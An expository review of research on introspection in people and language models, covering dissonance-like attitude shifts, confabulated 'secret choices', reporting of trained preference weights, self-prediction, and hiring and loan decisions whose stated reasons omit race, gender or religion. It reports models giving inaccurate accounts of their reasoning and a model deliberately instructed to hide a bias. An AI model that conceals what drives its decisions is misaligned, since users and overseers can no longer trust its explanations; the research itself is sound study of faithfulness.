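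The researchers expected critics to object that a model that has just written 600 words of praise is more likely to produce further praise. They argue that this cannot explain the effect of choice, because the model writes the praise whether or not it is given a choice. To check whether the model had written better essays when it had a choice, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 Putin essays for qualities such as clarity and how favourably they portrayed Putin. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has an analogue of the human self, but deny that this makes it conscious. Mahzarin Banaji, one of the researchers, was less cautious in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), saying that the shift was larger when GPT "believed" it had freely chosen the essay.

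### Whether the wording is enough

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject that conclusion in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They point out that everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context window, so attributing an effect to the context is compatible with any explanation of it. The question is why this particular difference in wording had this particular effect. Small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers considerably, and nobody takes that as evidence of a self.

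The two sets of instructions differed in more than choice. One included a statement that the researchers had enough essays on one side, and the other included "must" and "I insist". A model might treat an insistent request as a sign that the essay reflects only the requester's wishes, or it might write more guardedly after a blunt command. Testing one wording of each instruction 150 times shows that those two wordings reliably produce different results, but not that choice causes the difference. To show that, researchers would need to test many different ways of giving and withholding a choice.

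Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. Ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay in both cases, so the model didn't need to have written the essay for its ratings to shift. This is a serious problem for any account based on dissonance or self-perception, because people don't infer their own politics from an essay a stranger wrote.

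However, they did not repeat the second study, so they never tested the choice effect that the claim about selfhood depends on. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answer that they had only ever described mimicry, and offer new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. Their case would be strongest if the choice effect appeared when the model wrote the essay but not when somebody else did. If being told "you can freely choose" had the same effect on ratings after another person's essay, the model's own choice could hardly be the explanation.

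### A choice effect without a clear human original

Lehr and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's ratings shifted a good deal even when it had no choice. They considered this untypical of people and attributed it to the way language models work, but they considered the choice effect humanlike. The replication suggests almost the reverse, since people's attitudes did shift without a choice and having one made no difference. If GPT-4o is imitating people, its imitation is closer to the classic account of them than to the largest set of data.

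GPT-4o may be reproducing a pattern from its training text, though this is an inference that neither side in the dispute has tested. Cognitive dissonance is in most psychology textbooks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, so the training text probably contained many statements that people change their minds more after a free choice. The prompt also closely copied the instructions used in dissonance experiments. A model that has learned this pattern could reproduce it without anything like discomfort, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one because that is how people describe addition.

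The textbooks may not be necessary, though. In ordinary writing, people usually hold the opinions they volunteer but often don't hold those they are told to express. A model that learned this pattern would produce a more favourable rating after a voluntary essay than after a compulsory one. Bem thought people make this inference about themselves, but the model could make it about any author.

Two experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers could train a small model on text without the dissonance literature and see whether the choice effect still appears. They could also train one on textbooks that describe an invented effect, such as people changing their minds more after writing in the morning, and see whether the model shows it. Until someone runs such experiments, the wording of the prompts remains an equally good explanation.

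### Seeing one's own earlier answer

A single-letter answer is better than an essay for testing whether a model draws conclusions from its own behaviour, because an essay also contains arguments. In a study of changes of mind, Kumaran and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and used the probability it gave to its answer as a measure of confidence. Then they asked again, either leaving the first answer in the conversation or replacing it with "xx". In most versions they added advice from a fictitious second model, along with a statement of its usual accuracy.

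On average, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the answer contained nothing Gemma couldn't work out again from the question. With the answer hidden and no advice, its confidence was almost exactly what it should have been.

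The model may simply have copied the letter. To check, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the forged answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was still using the question. But about a quarter of the time it kept an obviously wrong answer that it had never given. That figure is an average over different kinds of advice, some of which favoured the wrong answer. The test resembles a swapped choice, although the researchers didn't ask the model to justify the answer.

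They suggest that the model treats its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it, which is close to Bem's idea. "I chose B, so I must have had grounds for B" is reasonable for someone who has forgotten the grounds, but less so when the model can still see the question. The model did not stick to an answer in this way when it took the answer to be another model's, though such an answer should, if anything, carry more weight because it adds an independent opinion.

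This seems to conflict with Cummins and colleagues' finding that it made no difference who wrote the essay. Both results can be right, because an essay praising Putin can affect a later rating through its content, whoever wrote it, while the letter B has almost no content beyond the fact that someone chose it, so it matters who did. The latitude questions are therefore better evidence of self-perception in a model than the Putin essays are. The objection about wording still applies to them, since the researchers changed the apparent author by changing the prompt.

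The human version of this test relies on people forgetting some of their choices. *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people chose between items they had rated about equally. Afterwards they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower, but only when they correctly remembered which they had chosen. The same was true of patients with amnesia. People may remember a choice better when they had a stronger initial preference, so remembering may not have caused the change. With Gemma, the researchers controlled when the earlier answer was available, which removes that doubt.

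### Choices that nobody made

In all these cases there was an earlier essay or answer to draw on. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked what a model reports when there wasn't one. The experiment used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B:

1. Show the model ten numbered options and tell it to choose one secretly, replying only "DONE".
2. Ask it later which one it chose.
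3. Repeat the game many times and compare the answers.

The answers were spread across all ten options. A person who answered this way might have picked a different option each time and remembered it. The models can't have done so, because every game had the same text up to "DONE". With the same text and the same fixed parameters, a model computes the same activations, so nothing inside it could have represented option 3 in one game and option 7 in another. The answers diverged only when the software picked the words of the final answer. The models might have leaned slightly towards the same option in every game without having chosen it. A model that could write private reasoning before "DONE" might have recorded a choice there, but these models had no such record.

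When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In a separate test, they recalled the chosen item itself in all 160 cases. The models can therefore remember a secret choice when one exists. These results also cast doubt on earlier research by Luo and colleagues, who asked models about a secret at several points in a game and concluded from the changing answers that the models' beliefs were drifting. In Shkolnikov's tests, the answers drifted in much the same way when no choice existed and hardly at all when one did.

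"I chose 7" is an unusually clear case of confabulation in a model. A researcher can tell that the report is ungrounded without estimating how many answers a cue changed or trusting a tracing method. Better introspection wouldn't have found a number either, because the model hadn't picked one, and it should have said so. However, the instruction to choose secretly and the later question both presupposed that it had, so the model might have named a number just to play along with the game.

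Shkolnikov had software select a number at random according to the model's probabilities, then added it to the conversation. The models' later answers agreed with that number about 99% of the time, and the models also gave reasons for it. Those reasons can't have caused the choice, because the random selection came first. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, the models gave that reason when asked.

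## How accurately people and models report what drove a choice

Most choices depend on the options, unlike the random numbers that Shkolnikov's models tried to justify. Once someone has made enough choices, a researcher can estimate how much each feature of the options influenced them and compare the estimates with what the person reports. This method measures how accurate an explanation is, whereas tests with a planted hint usually record only whether the explanation mentions the hint.

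### Estimating weights from choices

Suppose Mira is choosing between two flats that differ in size, quiet and light. For each flat, she scores each attribute from 0 to 1, multiplies the score by a weight for how much that attribute matters to her, and adds up the results. Her weights are 0.6 for size, 0.3 for quiet and 0.1 for light.

| | Size | Quiet | Light | Mira's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
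| Flat A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Flat B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

Flat A's total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59, so she takes it by a narrow margin. A researcher sees only the choice, and many other sets of weights would have led to it. Far fewer would fit a hundred choices between different pairs of flats. A common way to find the best fit is logistic regression, which predicts each choice from the differences between the options:

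log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *w*₁ × (difference in size) + *w*₂ × (difference in quiet) + *w*₃ × (difference in light)

Here *p* is the probability that she chooses flat A, and the *w*s are the weights to estimate.

The researcher then asks Mira for her weights and calculates the correlation between the two sets, which is 1 if they match in pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. If she says 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.92. If she says 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.35, although she still puts size first. A single choice is a poor test of an explanation, because for this pair of flats the more accurate report wrongly predicts flat B and the less accurate one correctly predicts flat A.

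Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove introspection, because Mira might have inferred her weights from her own choices. Researchers therefore also need to measure how accurately an observer can infer her weights from those choices.

### People choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 Americans, 723 of whom made choices themselves. Each of the 723 chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films, using a table of nine attributes, such as kitchen quality or nearby traffic. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

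Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people added up weighted attributes as Mira does, although earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did. The others simplified the task, for example by basing their choice on one attribute or by giving equal weight to every attribute they considered. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted several models to each person's choices and used the one that fit best.

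The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so naming it was enough to give a correlation of 1. Leaving out people who relied on one attribute lowers the averages slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, while guessing would be correct about 17% of the time.

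The other 421 participants were observers. Each saw all of one original participant's choices, then tried to report that person's weights. Unlike the choosers, they earned a bonus for accuracy. Even so, their average correlation was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 for films (about 0.32). By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, this gap is evidence of introspection. The comparison is also more informative than their job applicant study because it uses individuals rather than group averages.

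The choosers may still have had more ordinary private information. Someone who already knows she hates traffic can report this without having noticed how she chose. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. Those checks are fairly indirect, since sharing someone's age and sex reveals little about their attitude to traffic. The researchers suggest that a better test would use a subtle visual cue to shift how much weight people give each feature, then see whether their reports shift too.

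That test would also bring the method closer to the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues asked only about attributes they had set out in a table, whereas nobody had told the shoppers that position might matter. The two experiments don't contradict each other, since people may know how they weighed the reasons they were considering and still miss other influences.

Decision scientists had expected much worse. Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 of them, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

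In a student thesis by Farber (2026), 471 people each made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% then named as most important the attribute that appeared to influence their choices most. Guessing would give about 11%. But 27 choices are very few for estimating how much weight a person gives to each of nine attributes, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed many more to measure one person's weights accurately. Much of the mismatch may come from poor estimates rather than poor self-knowledge.

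### Random preferences trained into GPT-4o

A language model can often say what matters in a flat by using common sense, which probably guides its choices as well. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that common sense could not predict:

1. Invent 100 shoppers, each buying a different kind of thing. Macbeth, for instance, is buying a flat. Give each shopper random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes.
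2. Fine-tune the model on 50 choices by each shopper, without ever showing it the weights.
3. Have the model make 50 new choices for each shopper, and estimate the weights it now uses.
4. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute when choosing for that shopper.

The models learned the preferences well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the random weights and the weights they then used. Their reports correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains almost none of the accuracy. Nor does self-perception in its usual form, because the models' choices were not in the context window when they reported.

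Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Since the new training didn't include the test shoppers' weights, the models must have drawn on what they had learned from the choices. The training may have improved their access to that information or only taught them how to express it on the scale.

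It also helped with 100 new shoppers for whom the models had no trained preferences. The accuracy of the models' reports about these native preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could again explain this result, because a model that expects people to like large flats will choose large flats and also say that size matters. Random weights rule this out in the main experiment but not here, and no other model tried to guess the native weights for comparison.

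### Why the human and model correlations cannot be ranked

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' correlations resemble the 0.80 found in people, and suggest that models and people have similar accuracy. However, the figures come from different tasks and different calculations.

| | People choosing homes or films | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Their own | Random ones for invented shoppers |
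| Attributes | Nine | Five |
| Calculation | One correlation per person, then an average | One correlation across 500 weights for 100 shoppers |
| Earlier choices | People had just made them and could remember them | Not in the context window |
| Training in accurate reporting | None | None for 0.54 and 0.50; some for 0.74 and 0.75 |

The human average fell from 0.86 to 0.57 when the choices concerned films instead of homes, so it isn't clear which human figure to use. Many people also made the task easy by relying on one attribute, while random weights almost never give a model such a simple preference to report. But people had to report preferences across nine attributes without being trained to do it.

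Comparing each group's advantage over an outsider doesn't solve the problem, because the human observers had seen 100 choices, while the original GPT-4o had seen none of the choices made by its fine-tuned version.

### When the stated reason is not the main one

In ordinary use, people are more likely to ask a model for its main reason than for a list of weights. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how accurately models report that reason, using four model families with and without extended reasoning. Each prompt rated two drugs, policies or pieces of software as low, medium or high on four attributes. The model chose one option and named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers used the same model's other choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute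 the model named had the largest weight in only 61.0% of cases.

That figure understates the models' accuracy. Freedman and Toni identified the main reason for the choice that their weights predicted, but in about a fifth of cases the model had chosen the other option. It was then unlikely to cite an attribute that favoured the option it had rejected. If the models' answers never matched the identified reason in those cases, they matched it in about 76% of the rest.

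Some of the remaining mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were nearly tied. In a further analysis based on the option the model had actually chosen, the researchers ranked cases by the gap between the top two attributes. The stated and estimated reasons disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter with the largest.

Other disagreements were real errors. In 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the estimated main reason, Freedman and Toni removed each attribute in turn and asked the model to choose again. Removing the estimated main reason changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated reason. So the stated reason was often a real influence but not the most important one. The models almost never cited a plainly irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's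 label. On this task, their explanations more often had the wrong emphasis than an invented cause.

Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the estimated main reason in 61.3% of cases, almost exactly as often as the reason a model gave with its choice. The models apparently gained no accuracy by giving a reason along with the choice.

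### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

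score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it adds 6 of a possible 20 points and scores 30%. The 18 models scored from 11% to 37%.

To check whether any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, with margins from 1.7 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 to 4.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access.

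The advantage is consistent but small, since the other model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The advantage may not require introspection. A model that relies heavily on chest pain will tend to mention it in its explanation and rely on it again with the next patient, even if it never examines how it reached its first answer. The other model had seen only one of the first model's answers, and might have written a better explanation after seeing a hundred.

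Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Whether models can predict themselves better than others can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of privileged access in models. The researchers asked models about answers the models hadn't yet given. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and is asked for the second character of its response, the correct answer is "u".

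To make the comparison fair, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned both Meta's Llama 70B and GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama correctly predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

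The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o again to answer some questions differently, without training it to predict the new answers. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. This suggests the model wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself from the earlier examples.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. On this account, Llama works out internally that it would say "Fuji", then finds the second letter. That would be privileged access and a kind of introspection, but only into what the model would say. Llama could correctly answer "u" without being able to report what led it to choose Fuji over Everest. The models also did badly when the response they had to simulate was long, for example when they had to name the main character of a story they would write.

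*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in a test closer to explanation. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour under changed conditions, and also to judge such claims about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models' small size may matter, since GPT-3.5, the weakest model in Binder's study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points. Self-simulation may also help less with these questions.

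Models do even worse without special training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at just 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28.

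Other models' answers about themselves did better still, at 0.35. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers averaged those answers, which removes some of the noise. The comparison with AI agents in general doesn't have this problem. It suggests that untrained models mostly describe themselves using a theory of how AI systems behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people use shared theories of human behaviour.

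The models did predict rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Before their training, Binder's models also predicted themselves about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After it, they were good at predicting short answers that they could work out at once. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour across many situations, including long tasks with many steps, which are harder for a model to simulate. They also found that fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

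### What simpler methods can reproduce

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that several apparent successes at introspection don't require self-knowledge. In one type of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups by a pattern in a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. The model might succeed without reading its own activations, because the groups may also differ in meaning or in some other visible way.

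Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well as the model or better, although it used only the text, not the model's later processing. In another version, when they chose a pattern that didn't follow the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it could get by always giving the more common label.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study where models predicted how strongly they would hold to a known fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. On one measure, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the names involved was right 50%. They also question whether models that detect injected concepts are monitoring their activations, because some models mistake an unusual prompt for an injection.

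Their criticism does little to undermine the two main fine-tuning studies. They accept that Binder's models have privileged access, and they call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. But they point out that an outsider with enough of GPT-4o's choices can estimate the weights behind them, just as the researchers did. GPT-4o therefore has an advantage over someone who sees only one conversation, but not over someone who can question it thousands of times.

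Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard for introspection, which requires the model to represent its own processing *as* its own processing. Neither study meets this standard. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too high may be accurate without representing anything about itself. Similarly, GPT-4o might have learned to choose flats with low ceilings for Macbeth and separately stored the fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspect.

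Lindsey is more confident that reports of trained tendencies rely partly on introspection. One reason is a study in which researchers made a model take more risks by training only a single pattern added to its activations. The model could still report the tendency. A single pattern is less likely to also store a separate fact about the tendency, though it could affect the choices and the self-description independently.

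For someone who wants an explanation, Singh's stricter standard matters less than whether the report and the choice have the same cause. If a model stores the two separately, later training could change its choices and leave its explanation out of date. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a shared cause in open models, using the same method of training random preferences into them.

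A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to choose according to random preferences long before it could report them accurately. Early in training, its choices already fitted those preferences well (0.82), but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After more training on choices alone, the fit rose to 0.92 and the correlation to 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their new preferences accurately.

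Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models, training each pair on the choices of one new character. One model in each pair reported its preferences accurately and the other did not. The researchers estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones, which may be too late in the model's processing to affect the report.

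If so, storing the preferences in earlier layers should make the reports more accurate. The researchers tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences, this time training only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Its reports became much more accurate. This is good evidence that some accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices and aren't correct just by chance. However, a similarity of 0.34 means that most of the pattern is not shared, and all the evidence comes from artificial preferences that the researchers trained into the models.

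## Hiring and lending decisions whose stated reasons omit the bias

Estimating the weights behind someone's choices, as Morris and colleagues did for homes and films, assumes that the weights stay the same across options. When people choose between job applicants, the weights can depend on who the applicant is. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but less streetwise. The researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each background.

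The evaluators favoured the man by changing their view of what the job required, not by crediting him with different strengths from a woman with the same background. They rated education as more important for a police chief when the man was educated than when he was streetwise, but they made no such change for the woman. An evaluator who then says "we need an educated chief" gives a reason consistent with the man's file, but omits that they would have cared less about education if he hadn't had it.

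In another study, the job was professor of women's studies, and the criteria shifted in favour of women. Uhlmann and Cohen also had some evaluators commit to their criteria for police chief before learning the applicant's gender. These evaluators didn't discriminate, while those who set their criteria afterwards did.

Uhlmann and Cohen conclude that shifting the criteria helps cause the discrimination. If so, the stated reason is partly faithful, because the evaluator did choose the man for his education, though his gender made education seem important. But committing to criteria in advance might also reduce discrimination by taking away an excuse. An evaluator who wants the man but has already written that street experience matters most will find it awkward to cite his degree as the reason for choosing him.

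Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, focus on how people justify biased choices through casuistry, or specious reasoning that supports what someone already wants to do. If one applicant has the better degree and another has more experience, an evaluator can justify choosing either by deciding which qualification matters more. In six studies of hiring and college admissions, people inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, whether the preference was based on gender or race. Norton and colleagues argue that this lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. The final decision looks the same whether an evaluator believes her own justification, which is confabulation, or knowingly picks a convenient criterion, which is lying.

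### The same résumé under two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés for IT jobs and asked whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, so the same résumé might belong to Tamika Williams or Todd Baker. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias.

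With short, simple prompts, the models treated the two versions almost alike. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted Meta's remarks about diversity.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it too. They found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a significant gap, though this is less striking because the prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length, because earlier work had suggested that the reasoning of such models is more faithful. It recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés,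 its decision changed when the name changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender in those cases either.

In one of them, the model listed the same weaknesses for Tamika and Todd: a military or government background, an unpolished résumé and doubtful experience with current technology. It rated Tamika "interview-worthy despite some format issues", citing her 20 years of experience and her engineering degree. Todd had the same experience and degree, but the model rejected him, citing those weaknesses.

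Some of the 63 decisions might have changed on a second run with the same name, especially for résumés near the cut-off, and in those cases the name had no influence to report. But chance can't explain the overall gap. To test the cause directly in four open models, the researchers also used a separate set of invented cases to find the activation patterns that distinguish Black from white and male from female applicants. When they held those patterns at a neutral midpoint while each model read the résumés, the gaps fell below 2.5 points.

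### Searching for biases nobody has suggested

Karvonen and Marks had to guess in advance that race and gender would matter. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing. They look for unverbalized biases, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites. "Bias" here means any such shift, fair or unfair. The procedure goes like this:

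1. Sort the applications into ten groups and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. For each factor, have another model edit applications into pairs. To vary gender, for example, it turns "Christopher" into "Christina" and "he" into "she".
3. Have a further model inspect a sample of the pairs, and drop the factor if too many of them differ in other ways that could matter.
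4. Run the tested model on the original applications, and drop any factor that it cites in more than 30% of its answers.
5. Run it on both versions of each pair and find the pairs where it accepted one version and rejected the other. Drop any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of these flipped pairs.
6. Test whether the flips favour one version more than chance would allow. Start with a small batch and add more until the result is clear or looks hopeless.

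The third step removed 235 of 556 proposed factors. It removed résumé length, for example, because the longer versions also listed more achievements, which an employer may reasonably prefer.

The sixth step uses McNemar's test. Let *b* be the number of pairs where the model accepted only the first version, *c* the number where it accepted only the second, and *n* the total number of pairs:

- Effect = (*b* − *c*) / *n*
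- Test statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Pairs that got the same decision twice count toward neither *b* nor *c*. If the factor has no effect, *b* and *c* should be about equal and the statistic should be small. Arcuschin and colleagues require stronger evidence when they test more factors, since some would otherwise pass by chance.

They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how many models had each unverbalized bias.

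| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured racial or ethnic minorities | Other biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish speakers (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Fluent English (3), formal tone (2), minority religions (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. A third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, but the researchers computed them with a method meant for two separate groups of applicants. They compared each application with an edited copy of itself, so McNemar's test suits the design better.

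To check the whole procedure, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide it. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It also correctly discarded all 40 of the biases they had told the model to state openly.

### What the 30% threshold leaves out

A factor cited in the reasoning for 29% of flipped pairs still counts as unverbalized, so the term means "rarely cited", not "never cited". A stricter limit would be risky because the model that checks for citations makes mistakes. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples, and when they disagreed, it was more often because the model marked a citation that the readers did not find. At a threshold of zero, one such error could hide a real bias. The exact threshold matters little in most cases, because models tend to cite a factor either often or hardly ever. Only about 8% of the citation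 rates for flipped pairs were between 20% and 40%.

The factors that the threshold removes suggest that a model's stated reasons are often accurate. Of 99 factors that significantly shifted QwQ-32B's loan decisions, the threshold removed 96 because the reasoning cited them. Some cited factors had much larger effects than race or gender. In one hiring test, a candidate who lived in the job's city rather than a distant country was 20 percentage points more likely to get an interview, and the reasoning cited location in every flipped pair. A model's reasoning can therefore be a fairly good guide to its main considerations while omitting one that has a small effect but would matter to a court.

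Training a model to reason at length made no difference here. QwQ-32B and a conventional model built on the same base cited almost exactly the same share of their significant factors (104 of 107 for the conventional model). Other researchers, however, had found that reasoning models mention planted hints far more often than conventional models do.

Grok's answers discussed race the most openly. In admissions, it discussed one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It wrote that an applicant named Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority and would add "diversity value". In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Grok had no unverbalized biases in admissions, but Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying biases still exist. They can't know this for most of the factors,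 because when the model often cites a factor, the procedure drops it before testing whether it has any effect.

### One sentence about religion

In one loan application, Miguel Garcia, a 44-year-old professor with an excellent credit score of 774, asks for $3,918 for a holiday abroad. His debt-to-income ratio, the share of his income that goes on debt payments, is high at 53.6%. When the application added that he was a practising Christian who regularly attended church, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it. It wrote that his debts and the optional purpose of the loan created "unnecessary financial risk" despite his credit score. When the added sentence instead said that he was a practising Hindu involved in temple activities, the model approved the loan and wrote that his creditworthiness and the small size of the loan outweighed the same debt ratio.

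Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more approvals. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed between versions, well under the threshold.

The two sentences about Miguel don't isolate the effect of religion, because only the Hindu version says that he is "actively involved" in his community, which a lender might see as a sign of reliability. The editing model wrote each pair separately, so this difference may not recur across all 2,500.

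The 12.4% also needs the correction for chance that applies to planted hints, because the model answered each version only once, with some randomness. For a net difference of 92 approvals, the reported significance level implies roughly 350 flipped pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Religion may have caused only about 92 of these flips. The reasoning cited religion in about 43 of the 350. If all 43 were among the 92, the corrected rate would be about 47%, which is over the threshold. If the citations were spread evenly, the rate would stay at 12.4%. The omission is probably real, but this example can't show how often the model left out religion when it had affected the decision.

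### Changing the criteria and changing the facts

Claude's two answers about Miguel look much like the behaviour of Uhlmann and Cohen's evaluators, in that the facts stay the same but their importance shifts to suit the decision. In another loan case, Claude's judgement of whether a fact was credible changed too. Andre Thompson, a janitor, reported an income of $156,564. Claude called this suspiciously high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American. Uhlmann and Cohen's evaluators saw the man and the woman as having the same strengths, and changed only the requirements of the job.

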